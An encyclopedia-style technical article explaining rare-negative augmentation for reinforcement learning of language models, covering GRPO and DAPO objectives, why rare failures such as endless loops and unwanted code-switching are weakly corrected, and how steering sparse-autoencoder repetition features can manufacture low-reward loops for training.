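# Rare-negative augmentation in reinforcement learning for language models

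## What rare-negative augmentation is and the training it changes

Rare-negative augmentation is a technique for reinforcement learning of language models, in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them and shifts towards the answers that scored well. It addresses faults that occur too rarely for ordinary training to have much effect on them. Developers deliberately make the model commit such a fault, give that answer a low score, and train on it alongside the model's ordinary answers.

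The standard example is endless repetition, where an answer gets stuck in a loop of the same content. *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, Liquid AI's January 2026 account of its small reasoning model for phones, reports how often this happened on a set of representative prompts. The model looped in 15.74% of answers at an early stage of training, 4.32% just before reinforcement learning, and 0.36%, or about one in 280, after it. If training continued from there with eight answers to each prompt, roughly one prompt in 35 would produce a loop, and the other 34 would give the training no loops to penalise. Liquid AI penalised repeated phrases early in its reinforcement learning, but a penalty of any size affects only the loops that occur.

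The few loops that remain are still harmful. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centric model, points out that a looping answer never reaches a conclusion, and that one looping call can stall a whole episode when the model works as an agent. Loops may also be more frequent in use than in training if training samples answers at a high temperature and users run the finished model at a low one (temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each word). In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest at several temperatures. At temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable continuation, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of its answers. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

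Researchers need a rule for what counts as a loop. Pipis and colleagues count an answer as looping if it contains the same sequence of 30 units of text at least 20 times. The labelling instructions in *Right On Q* (2026) require about eight consecutive repetitions of a unit such as a sentence or a formula step, or a stuck stretch of about 1,000 characters. They exclude finite tables and derivations that the model redoes several times in different words, even if the repetition is wasteful.

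### One training step

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy.

In each step of online reinforcement learning, the trainer samples a group of G complete answers, called rollouts, from the policy for a prompt. A checking program or a second model gives each rollout a reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The trainer then calculates each rollout's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average. It updates the policy's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage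 less probable. The training is called "online" because the next step samples from the updated policy.

The most common version of this procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needed a second network of about the policy's own size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and uses the group's average reward as the yardstick. For rollout i with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

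$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of the rollout receives this same number.

In a group of eight rollouts, five correct and three wrong, the mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{5 \cdot 3}/8$, about 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, about +0.77, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484, about −1.29. If one of the wrong rollouts was a loop and the other two contained arithmetic errors, all three still get −1.29, because each has a reward of 0. Some trainers, including Liquid AI, don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.375 and −0.625.

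How strongly such a group moves the model depends on how much its rewards disagree. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work this out exactly for rewards of 0 and 1. If k of the G rollouts are correct, the GRPO update on that prompt is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the correct rollouts more probable, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same average for the wrong ones. The result holds for the first update after sampling. The factor σ is 0.48 when five of eight rollouts are correct, 0.33 when seven are, and zero when all eight are. A group in which every rollout earns the maximum reward is called saturated. It contributes nothing, and neither does a group in which every rollout fails. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics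 problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong.

This makes a rare fault harder to remove. Late in training, a model answers many of its prompts well, and on those prompts a rollout that loops would often be the only one that differs.

### The clipped objective and DAPO's changes to it

Trainers usually take several small update steps on each batch of rollouts before they sample again, so the policy drifts away from the version that wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for the drift and also limits it. It maximises

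$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

with

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}.$$

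The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts q and over the groups sampled for them.
- $o_i$ is the i-th rollout, $L_i$ its length in tokens, $o_{i,t}$ its t-th token and $o_{i,<t}$ everything before that token.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current parameters θ, and $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ is the policy as it stood when it wrote the rollouts.
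- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's probability now to its probability then.
- clip leaves the ratio alone between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and β sets the price of moving.

The ratio equals 1 at the first update on a batch. DeepSeekMath made only one update per batch, so its clip had no effect. With more updates, the effect of the clip depends on the sign of the advantage, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on post-training. When the advantage is positive, the objective goes flat once the token's ratio rises above 1 + ε, and the token's probability is no longer pushed up. When the advantage is negative, the downward push stops once the ratio falls below 1 −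 ε. A token with a negative advantage whose probability has risen still gets the full downward push.

DAPO, short for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, is the variant on which the Qwen team built rare-negative augmentation. It keeps the GRPO advantage. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives the objective as

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{DAPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_1+\dots+L_G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right],$$

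subject to the condition that each group contains at least one correct and at least one incorrect rollout.

Training omits the Kullback–Leibler term, on the argument that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. The clip has separate limits, 0.2 below and 0.28 above. With a single limit of 0.2, a token of probability 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before clipping stopped the increase, which holds back unusual but useful choices.

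DAPO enforces its condition on groups through dynamic sampling, in which the trainer discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until mixed ones fill the batch. The ByteDance experiments added changes one at a time, and the last, dynamic sampling, raised the score on a mathematics contest from 42 to 50. Dynamic sampling also makes the time per step hard to predict, so the Qwen team switched it off.

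Of DAPO's changes to GRPO, the change to averaging affects loops most directly. GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout and then over the rollouts, so a 20,000-token loop has the same total weight as a 1,000-token answer, and each token in the loop has one-twentieth the weight of a token in the answer. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight. If one rollout loops for 20,000 tokens and seven normal ones take 1,000 each, the loop supplies about 74% of the terms in the sum. *DAPO* cites the weak penalty on gibberish and repetition in very long answers as one reason for the change.

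DAPO also adds a length penalty to the reward. In the published run, the penalty was zero up to 16,384 tokens and then grew steadily to −1 at 20,480, where generation stopped. An endless loop receives this penalty without any special detector, but the model has to produce the loop first.

### Rare failures and where rollouts come from

A rare failure is an unwanted behaviour that appears in about 1% of ordinary rollouts or fewer. Loops at 0.36% qualify, as does unexpected code-switching, where the model writes in a language the prompt did not call for. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on tools for inspecting Alibaba's Qwen models, measured code-switching in two Qwen3 models after supervised fine-tuning on the larger of two datasets. Unexpected Chinese, Russian or Korean appeared at rates between 0.16% and 0.96%, depending on the language.

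An injected negative is a rollout that the trainer deliberately produces to show the failure and adds to training with a low reward. A normal rollout comes from the policy without any intervention. The difference matters because GRPO and DAPO assume that the policy wrote the answers it learns from. Data are on-policy if they come from the current policy. Data from an older version of the model, a different model, or the same model under some manipulation are off-policy. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, describe online, on-policy training as the dominant paradigm in reinforcement learning from human feedback. DeepSeekMath provides some evidence for preferring on-policy data. It compared fine-tuning a small model on correct answers taken only from the starting model with fine-tuning it on correct answers sampled afresh as the model changed. The two methods did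 about equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later.

Off-policy data need a correction called an importance weight, which is a sample's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. With these weights, averages over the distribution that produced the samples equal averages over the policy's distribution. The ratio ρ in the objectives above is an importance weight for one token. Its denominator is correct for a normal rollout, but for an injected negative it should be the probability under the manipulated model that wrote the text.

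### Steering and sparse autoencoders

One way to manipulate a model is to steer it. While a language model generates text, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers for every token, known as activations or the hidden state. Steering adds a direction to that list:

$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where h is the hidden state, d the direction and α the strength. A positive α makes the associated behaviour more likely and a negative α less likely, and the model's parameters stay as they were. In one example in *Qwen-Scope*, a model that had slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt went back to plain English once the researchers suppressed a single direction tied to Chinese text.

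Sparse autoencoders are one way to find such directions. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to encode its input and rebuild it from the code, and a sparse one must do this with few active elements at a time. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) gives a form that encodes an activation x as a list of feature values $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}} - \tau)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and τ is a learned threshold for each feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Training sets the matrices W and offsets b by minimising $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_0$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ for each nonzero feature. The Qwen autoencoders instead enforce sparsity by keeping only the 50 or 100 largest values. For the 8-billion-parameter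 Qwen3, they turn a hidden state of 4,096 numbers into about 64,000 possible features. Because so few features are active at once, researchers can often work out what one means from the texts that activate it, and each feature has a direction d that can be used for steering.

### The proposal, its name and its relatives

*Qwen-Scope*, published in May 2026, introduced the name "rare negative augmentation". For each prompt, the trainer samples G − 1 rollouts normally and produces one more while steering the model towards the failure that training is meant to reduce. The trainer then scores all G rollouts, computes their advantages and updates the model as usual. The Qwen team used this method against endless repetition in three Qwen3 models, and the repetition rate fell much faster than under DAPO alone.

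Rare-negative augmentation can produce a training signal from a group of rollouts that would otherwise give none. Suppose that eight normal rollouts would all have earned a reward of 1, so that every advantage was zero. If an injected loop that earns 0 replaces one of them, the mean drops to 0.875, the loop gets an advantage of −2.65 and the seven normal rollouts get +0.38 each. The update now pushes the policy away from the injected loop. But the loop gets the same advantage even if the policy would never have written it, and making a steered model's loop less likely may not make the policy's own loops less likely. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

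Rare-negative augmentation does not require steering, and related methods have other names. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes "negative rollout construction", which prompts the model to solve a problem as a student with a plausible misconception would, and puts two of the resulting wrong answers into each saturated group, with a group size of eight. This method aims to get more learning from mathematics problems that the model already solves every time, and wrong answers in mathematics are not generally a rare fault.

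Other methods train on failures that the model produced unaided. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) searched an archive of a model's past answers for repetitions and built about 40,000 preference pairs, each ranking a clean answer above a repetitive one to the same request. Before its reinforcement learning stage, Liquid AI generated six candidate answers per prompt and, whenever one looped, used it as the rejected answer in a pair regardless of its quality score. *Jais 3* uses Final Token Preference Optimization, which rejects the single token that starts a loop and prefers alternatives that the model itself ranked as plausible at that point. All three methods need natural loops. Liquid AI's model was still looping in about 15% of its answers when the company collected its pairs, so the company did not need to manufacture loops.

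## Estimating whether ordinary rollouts will correct a rare failure

Before manufacturing failures, a developer can estimate how often training would meet them anyway. Suppose that the failure appears in a fraction p of the policy's answers to a prompt, and that the G rollouts in a group are independent. All G rollouts avoid the failure with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the group contains at least one failure with probability

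$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

A group of 16 rollouts, the size used in the published DAPO run, has a 14.9% chance of containing at least one failure when the failure rate p is 1%, 7.7% when it is 0.5% and 1.6% when it is 0.1%. For an even chance of containing one, a group would need 69 rollouts at p = 1%, 139 at 0.5% and 693 at 0.1%.

A batch contains many groups, so some rare failures will appear in training. *DAPO* sampled 16 answers to each of 512 prompts per step. Among those 8,192 rollouts, a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time would appear about eight times. Whether eight examples are enough to correct the failure depends on how strongly they affect the policy update and on what else is in the batch.

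For this calculation, p should be measured with the prompts, temperature and length limit that training will use, since all of these can change the rate. A failure rate of 0.5% measured from 10,000 independent answers has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. If n independent answers contain no failures, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 answers without a failure are still consistent with a rate of about 0.1%. Several answers to the same prompt are less informative than answers to different prompts, because failures tend to cluster on certain prompts.

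### Why the push weakens as the failure gets rarer

A model with only two outcomes, failure and success, shows the basic difficulty. Let z be the failure's logit, the adjustable score that the policy turns into a probability, and fix the logit of success at zero. Then

$$p = \frac{e^z}{1+e^z}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

If a failure earns −1 and a success earns 0, the expected reward is J = −p, and its gradient is

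$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = -p(1-p).$$

The gradient on the failing answer's logit is −0.25 when half the answers fail and about −0.001 when one in a thousand does. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show that for a softmax policy with any number of possible answers, the gradient on an answer's logit equals the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

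Each training step changes z by the gradient times the learning rate. Let t be the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Then p changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -p^2(1-p)^2 \approx -p^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(t) \approx \frac{1}{1/p_0 + t},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting rate. The probability enters twice. A rare failure is seldom sampled, so its logit moves slowly, and a given movement of the logit removes less probability when there is little to remove. Halving the rate takes 100 units of t from 1%, 200 from 0.5% and 1,000 from 0.1%. If the push on z did not depend on p, each halving would take the same time. A steady supply of induced failures could provide such a push, provided that they resemble the policy's own failures closely enough.

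The slow decline also occurs with more than two outcomes. Mei and colleagues prove that the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible reward shrinks no faster than 1/t, even when the trainer knows the gradient exactly. Their proof covers policies with a separate logit for every answer, but a language model's answers share parameters, so penalising one loop may suppress others that training never sampled. The formula is therefore useful for comparing rates, but it can't predict how many steps a real run will need.

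*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that, for language models, the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards is small. In the two-outcome model that standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 0.03 at p = 0.1%. The result also holds under PPO. Adam, the standard optimiser for this kind of training, does not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little variation in reward still contribute little compared with the others.

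### What dividing by the group's standard deviation changes

In GRPO, this division makes the penalty on an isolated failure much larger. If G − 1 rollouts earn 1 and one earns 0, the mean is (G − 1)/G and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The advantages are

$$\hat{A}_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{G-1}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{success}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}.$$

In a group of 16 with one failure, the failure gets an advantage of −3.87 and each success gets +0.26, using the population standard deviation. Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the variance, gives the failure −3.75.

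The larger penalty applies only in groups that contain a failure. When p is small, a group contains exactly one with probability of about Gp, and such a group moves z in proportion to $-\sqrt{G-1}/G$ once the trainer averages over the rollouts. Multiplying the two gives an expected push of

$$-\sqrt{G-1}\;p.$$

For groups of 16, normalisation therefore makes the push 3.87 times as strong, but the push is still proportional to p. The rate falls as $1/(1/p_0 + \sqrt{G-1}\,t)$, which is faster than without normalisation but has the same long tail. Raising the group size from 16 to 64 roughly doubles the push and quadruples the number of rollouts the trainer must generate.

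*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives the exact expected update for binary rewards and any group size, and the limit above follows from that formula. It also covers the idealised case in which the trainer knows the true mean and standard deviation of the rewards. In that case, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$, where s is the probability of success, and the push on the failure's logit has size $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At p = 0.1% that is 0.032, compared with 0.0039 for groups of 16, so an analysis based on the idealised case would overstate the correction of this failure by a factor of about eight.

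### Groups that train the model but contain no rare failure

In practice a model also makes ordinary mistakes. Let q be the rate of ordinary errors, and suppose that the reward is 0 for an ordinary error and for a rare failure alike. A group can then have mixed rewards, and so update the policy, without containing the rare failure. The probability of this is

$$(1-p)^G - (1-p-q)^G - q^G.$$

The first term is the probability that no rollout shows the rare failure. The other two terms subtract the probabilities that all G answers are correct and that all G are ordinary errors. With q = 20% and G = 16, the formula gives the following figures.

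| Rate of the rare failure | Groups with at least one rare failure | Groups with mixed rewards and no rare failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 82.8% |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 89.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 95.7% |

At the lowest rate, almost every group has nonzero advantages, so a developer who monitored the share of such groups would see nothing wrong. A step of 8,192 rollouts would contain about 1,640 ordinary errors and eight rare failures. Dynamic sampling hardly changes this proportion, since most of the groups it keeps are mixed because of ordinary errors. Methods that restore a signal to saturated groups don't help either, because almost every group already has one.

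*F-GRPO* (2026) derives a formula of the same form for the opposite problem, the loss of rare correct answers. If training often reinforces common solutions without ever sampling an unusual one that earns the same reward, the unusual solution becomes less likely even as overall accuracy rises. The risk is highest at intermediate group sizes. In very small groups, all rollouts usually earn the same reward, so the model changes little, while very large groups usually include the unusual solution. For a rare failure with p = 0.5% and q = 20%, the probability of an active group without the failure peaks at about 17 rollouts, close to the group size in the DAPO run.

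*F-GRPO* compared groups of 2, 8 and 32 rollouts on contest mathematics. Going from 2 to 8 improved the chance that a single answer was correct but lowered the chance that at least one of 256 answers was. Groups of 32 did better than groups of 8 on both measures.

*F-GRPO* protects unusual correct answers by reducing updates on prompts the model mostly solves. This would make rare failures harder to correct, because those are the prompts where a rare failure is likely to be the only error. The method multiplies every advantage in a group of G rollouts by $(1-k/G)^\gamma$, where k is the number of correct rollouts and γ sets the strength. With γ = 1, the advantage of a lone failure among 16 rollouts shrinks from −3.87 to −0.24.

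### Rewards, length rules and prompts that hide the failure

The calculations so far assume that the training prompts can provoke the failure, that the failure earns a low reward, and that the trainer updates the model on rollouts containing it. If any of these assumptions is false, more sampling will not help.

*DAPO* gives a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, so only the length penalty distinguishes a loop from an arithmetic error. In a group of 12 correct answers, three arithmetic errors and one loop, the penalty lowers the loop's reward to −2. This changes the loop's advantage from −1.73 to −2.44 and each arithmetic error's advantage from −1.73 to −1.44. Rewarding only the final answer can also strengthen a failure that doesn't affect the answer. If a solution switches to Chinese halfway through but ends with the right number, it earns +1, and training makes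 it more likely if the group also contains wrong answers.

Rules for over-long answers can remove a failure from training altogether. *DAPO* also tested overlong filtering, which masks the loss of every answer that reaches the length limit. This avoids the noise of penalising sound reasoning that ran out of room, and it raised the contest score of plain GRPO from 30 to 36. But an endless loop always reaches the limit, so the filter masks every loop, and the policy gets no direct penalty for looping, however often it happens.

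*VL Norm* (2025) compared the two rules by training a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle with the rest of DAPO in place. Filtering produced the longest responses, probably because masked answers incur no penalty for running on, and the length penalty produced the shortest. Neither improved the score. The experiment did not measure loops directly.

The rate p also varies between prompts, which an average can hide. With an average of 0.5%, if every prompt fails at the same rate, 7.7% of groups of 16 contain a failure, nearly always just one. If instead 1% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, only 1% of groups contain failures, but each has about eight. Ordinary training gets a strong signal in the second case and may need no help. However, if the training set leaves out those prompts, p is zero during training while the failure persists in use. Sampling settings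 can have the same effect. If a model loops at low temperatures but seldom at high ones, training at a high temperature will produce few examples of looping.

How often a model unexpectedly code-switches depends partly on the language of the prompt. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested five models on prompts in six languages and found that answers to Thai and Arabic prompts switched to Chinese more often than answers to the others. A training set without Thai and Arabic prompts would have made the failure look rarer than it was and given the trainer fewer examples to penalise.

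### Code-switching before and after GRPO

The same work gives the most detailed evidence of how ordinary reinforcement learning affects a rare failure. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on about 210,000 or 110,000 examples, mostly in English and one of Chinese, Russian or Korean. They then ran GRPO on 10,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of ten languages, with eight rollouts per prompt. The reward was the percentage of words in the intended language.

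The test for each unwanted language used prompts in three other languages, with eight answers per prompt. This gave 27,568 answers each for Chinese and Russian, and 32,448 for Korean. An answer failed if it contained even one character in the wrong script. The table gives the percentage of answers that failed before and after GRPO, with the relative change in brackets.

| Model and size of fine-tuning set | Into Chinese | Into Russian | Into Korean |
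|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 210k | 0.74 → 0.74 (0%) | 0.57 → 0.49 (−14%) | 3.45 → 3.44 (0%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, 110k | 0.68 → 0.72 (+6%) | 0.42 → 0.36 (−14%) | 1.06 → 1.08 (+2%) |
| Gemma-2-9B, 210k | 0.78 → 0.78 (0%) | 0.12 → 0.16 (+33%) | 0.81 → 0.70 (−14%) |
| Gemma-2-9B, 110k | 0.80 → 0.78 (−3%) | 0.05 → 0.04 (−20%) | 0.50 → 0.48 (−4%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 210k | 1.16 → 0.52 (−55%) | 0.67 → 0.30 (−55%) | 0.57 → 0.37 (−35%) |
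| Llama-3.1-8B, 110k | 0.48 → 0.40 (−17%) | 0.79 → 0.34 (−57%) | 0.37 → 0.95 (+157%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 210k | 0.81 → 0.66 (−19%) | 0.19 → 0.11 (−42%) | 0.36 → 0.34 (−6%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 110k | 0.68 → 0.68 (0%) | 0.19 → 0.19 (0%) | 0.23 → 0.20 (−13%) |
| Qwen3-8B, 210k | 0.96 → 0.70 (−27%) | 0.16 → 0.09 (−44%) | 0.43 → 0.22 (−49%) |
| Qwen3-8B, 110k | 0.83 → 0.67 (−19%) | 0.17 → 0.06 (−65%) | 0.25 → 0.12 (−52%) |

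The changes in brackets are calculated from the rates beside them. For Qwen3-8B, several differ from the percentages that Deng and colleagues print and *Qwen-Scope* repeats. The printed changes for Chinese, Russian and Korean are −14%, −40% and −27% with the larger set, and −26%, −65% and −20% with the smaller. Some of the rates or percentages must therefore be wrong. If the rates are right, GRPO worked better against Korean in this model than the printed percentages imply.

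GRPO cut the rate by more than half in five of the 30 comparisons, and the median change was a 14% fall. Some of the small differences are probably due to chance. The rise from 0.12% to 0.16% in Gemma-2-9B, for instance, is from about 33 failing answers to 44. The increase in Korean in Llama-3.1-8B, from about 120 failing answers to 308, is too large to attribute to the sampling of test answers, though a second training run might give a different result.

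These results fit the prediction of a weak correction, but rarity can't fully explain them. The most common failure in the table, Korean text from Gemma-2-2B at 3.45%, barely changed. If the training prompts provoked it as often as the test prompts did, about a quarter of groups of eight would contain a failure. Russian text from Qwen3-8B was about twenty times rarer, yet it fell by 65%.

The reward may be part of the problem, because one stray Korean word in a 500-word answer lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points, while the test counts the whole answer as a failure. Legitimate foreign names and technical terms could easily cause larger differences in reward between rollouts. Learning rates also varied, because Deng and colleagues tuned them for each model. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which improved most, had learning rates five to seven times those of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-1.7B, but Gemma-2-2B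 had the highest rate and still changed little.

SASFT, the method that Deng and colleagues propose instead, does not need the failure to occur during training. It starts by finding sparse-autoencoder features that are active on text in the unwanted language L and much less active on text in other languages. It then adds a penalty to supervised fine-tuning whenever those features are too strong on text in another language:

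$$L_{\text{reduce}} = \mathbb{E}_{j\neq L}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_j}\Big[\sum_{s\in S_L}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_s(x)-\alpha_j\big)\Big], \qquad L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda L_{\text{reduce}}.$$

Here $D_j$ is the set of model activations x on training text in language j, and $S_L$ is the set of features for language L. The value $f_s(x)$ is the strength of feature s before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero. The threshold $\alpha_j$ is the feature's average strength on text in language j, so the penalty applies only to strength above that average, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The main experiments used two features in each of the last two layers.

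Every token of ordinary text in another language can contribute to this loss, so the strength of the loss does not depend on p. SASFT cut code-switching by more than half in 23 of the 30 comparisons and ended with a lower rate than GRPO in 28 of them. In Qwen3-1.7B with the larger fine-tuning set, Korean text fell from 0.36% to 0.00%.

A simpler baseline also suggests that a signal at every token helps. It penalizes the total probability that the model assigns to tokens of the unwanted language at each position, without using an autoencoder. This baseline ended below GRPO in 19 of the 30 comparisons and tied with it in two. It was less reliable than SASFT, and with the larger fine-tuning set it raised Gemma-2-9B's rate of Chinese text from 0.78% to 0.96%.

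The Qwen team chose not to use the suppression loss against endless repetition, even though DAPO alone had only a modest effect on it. The features active in loops are also active when a model repeats a question on request or copies the options of a multiple-choice test. Suppressing them in training could damage both abilities.

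## Inducing a failure by steering the model's internal features

The Qwen team deliberately made the model loop by amplifying its repetition features. The team first looked for sparse-autoencoder features whose activation rises during a loop, then checked that these features cause loops, and finally used them to steer one rollout in every group during reinforcement learning. An earlier attempt to steer the model towards good answers had failed.

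### Finding the features

Researchers usually find a feature for steering by comparing texts that show a behaviour with texts that don't, and picking the features whose average activation differs most. Deng and colleagues found their language features this way. The method is less suitable for loops because features also respond to subject matter and particular words, and a loop repeats the same few words. If a model gets stuck on "so the triangle is isosceles", the comparison will turn up features for geometry along with any feature for repetition.

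The Qwen team therefore compared each loop with itself. It collected answers in which the model had looped spontaneously and, for each repeated token, measured every feature's activation at the token's first occurrence and at its last. For feature s and token w, the difference is

$$\Delta_s(w) = z_s(\text{last occurrence of } w) - z_s(\text{first occurrence of } w).$$

The features whose activation increased most from a token's first occurrence to its last were used as the repetition features. Comparing two occurrences of the same token controls for its identity. A feature for geometry should respond about equally to the first and last "triangle", so its difference is small, while a feature for repetition responds weakly to the first and strongly to the last.

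The last occurrence also comes later in the answer, so a feature that rises with length would pass this test too. *Qwen-Scope* gives some evidence against that explanation by plotting one repetition feature in Qwen3-8B over a looping answer and a normal one. The feature rose sharply around the start of the loop and stayed high, but remained near zero throughout the normal answer. A randomly chosen feature stayed near zero in both.

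This method needs natural loops to start from. At Liquid AI's final rate of 0.36%, a developer would have to sample about 28,000 answers to collect 100 loops. At the early rate of 15.74%, about 635 answers would be enough. A developer may therefore save compute by collecting loops from an earlier version of the model, provided that the same features drive looping in the later one.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a different approach that doesn't need natural loops. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, they searched GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features that produce repetition when amplified. They first used eight prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" to find the layers that contribute most to predicting another "Jack" instead of "Jackson". They then amplified each feature in the two most important layers separately,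 had the model answer questions, and scored the answers for repeated words. A feature qualified if its answers scored at least 0.4, a threshold they set from human judgements.

This search selects features by their effect, but it takes a lot of compute because the Llama autoencoder has about 32,000 features per layer and each one requires a new set of answers. The Qwen method only runs the autoencoder over loops that already exist.

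### Testing whether the features cause loops

A feature could become more active during a loop without helping to cause it, so the Qwen team steered Qwen3-8B's repetition features at several layers. Amplifying them on normal samples made the model repeat itself, and suppressing them on samples prone to looping reduced repetition below the baseline.

A developer needs only the first result to manufacture loops. The second matters for training because it suggests that natural loops depend on the same features. If they do, penalising steered loops is more likely to reduce natural ones.

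Steering a model strongly in almost any direction might damage its text, and damaged text may be repetitive. Amplifying a control feature by the same amount would show whether the effect is specific to the repetition feature. *Qwen-Scope* describes no such control for this test, but Yao and colleagues included one. They amplified either the repetition features or an equal number of other features, and in a separate condition deactivated the repetition features. The table gives their repetition scores for questions that ask for lists, where higher means more repetitive.

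| Model and layer | Unsteered | Other features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The difference between the repetition features and the control features partly results from how they were selected. The repetition features were chosen because amplifying them had made answers repetitive, and the control features came from the rest. Deactivating the repetition features is a more independent test, and it also lowered the repetition scores. It had little effect where there was little repetition to begin with. On simple factual questions, for example, it lowered Llama's score at layer 24 only from 0.19 to 0.17.

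### Features shared with useful repetition

The Qwen team found the same features active in endless loops and in legitimate repetition. It had expected the two to involve different features, because only the loops are a failure.

The method used to find the features may partly explain this overlap. Comparing a token's last occurrence with its first picks out any feature that marks text as already seen, whether the repetition is useful or not. Also comparing loops with legitimate copying might find a more specific feature, if one exists.

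The suppression loss can't distinguish between the two kinds of repetition, but a reward can because it applies to the whole answer. The scorer can give a high score to an answer that repeats a question as instructed and a low score to one that never stops. The update could still make the model less likely to repeat text in general, so a developer would need to test copying separately.

### Generating the loops and training on them

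The training procedure changes only how the trainer samples one of the G rollouts. Each step runs as follows:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts and keeps a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$.
2. For each prompt, it samples G − 1 rollouts from that copy in the normal way.
3. It samples one more rollout from the same copy under steering. At every generation step it adds αd to the hidden state, with the repetition feature's direction as d.
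4. A reward model scores all G rollouts.
5. The trainer computes the advantages from the G rewards.
6. It updates the policy one or more times by maximising the DAPO objective, then moves to the next batch.

The steering affects only the generation of the extra rollout, and the finished model runs without it.

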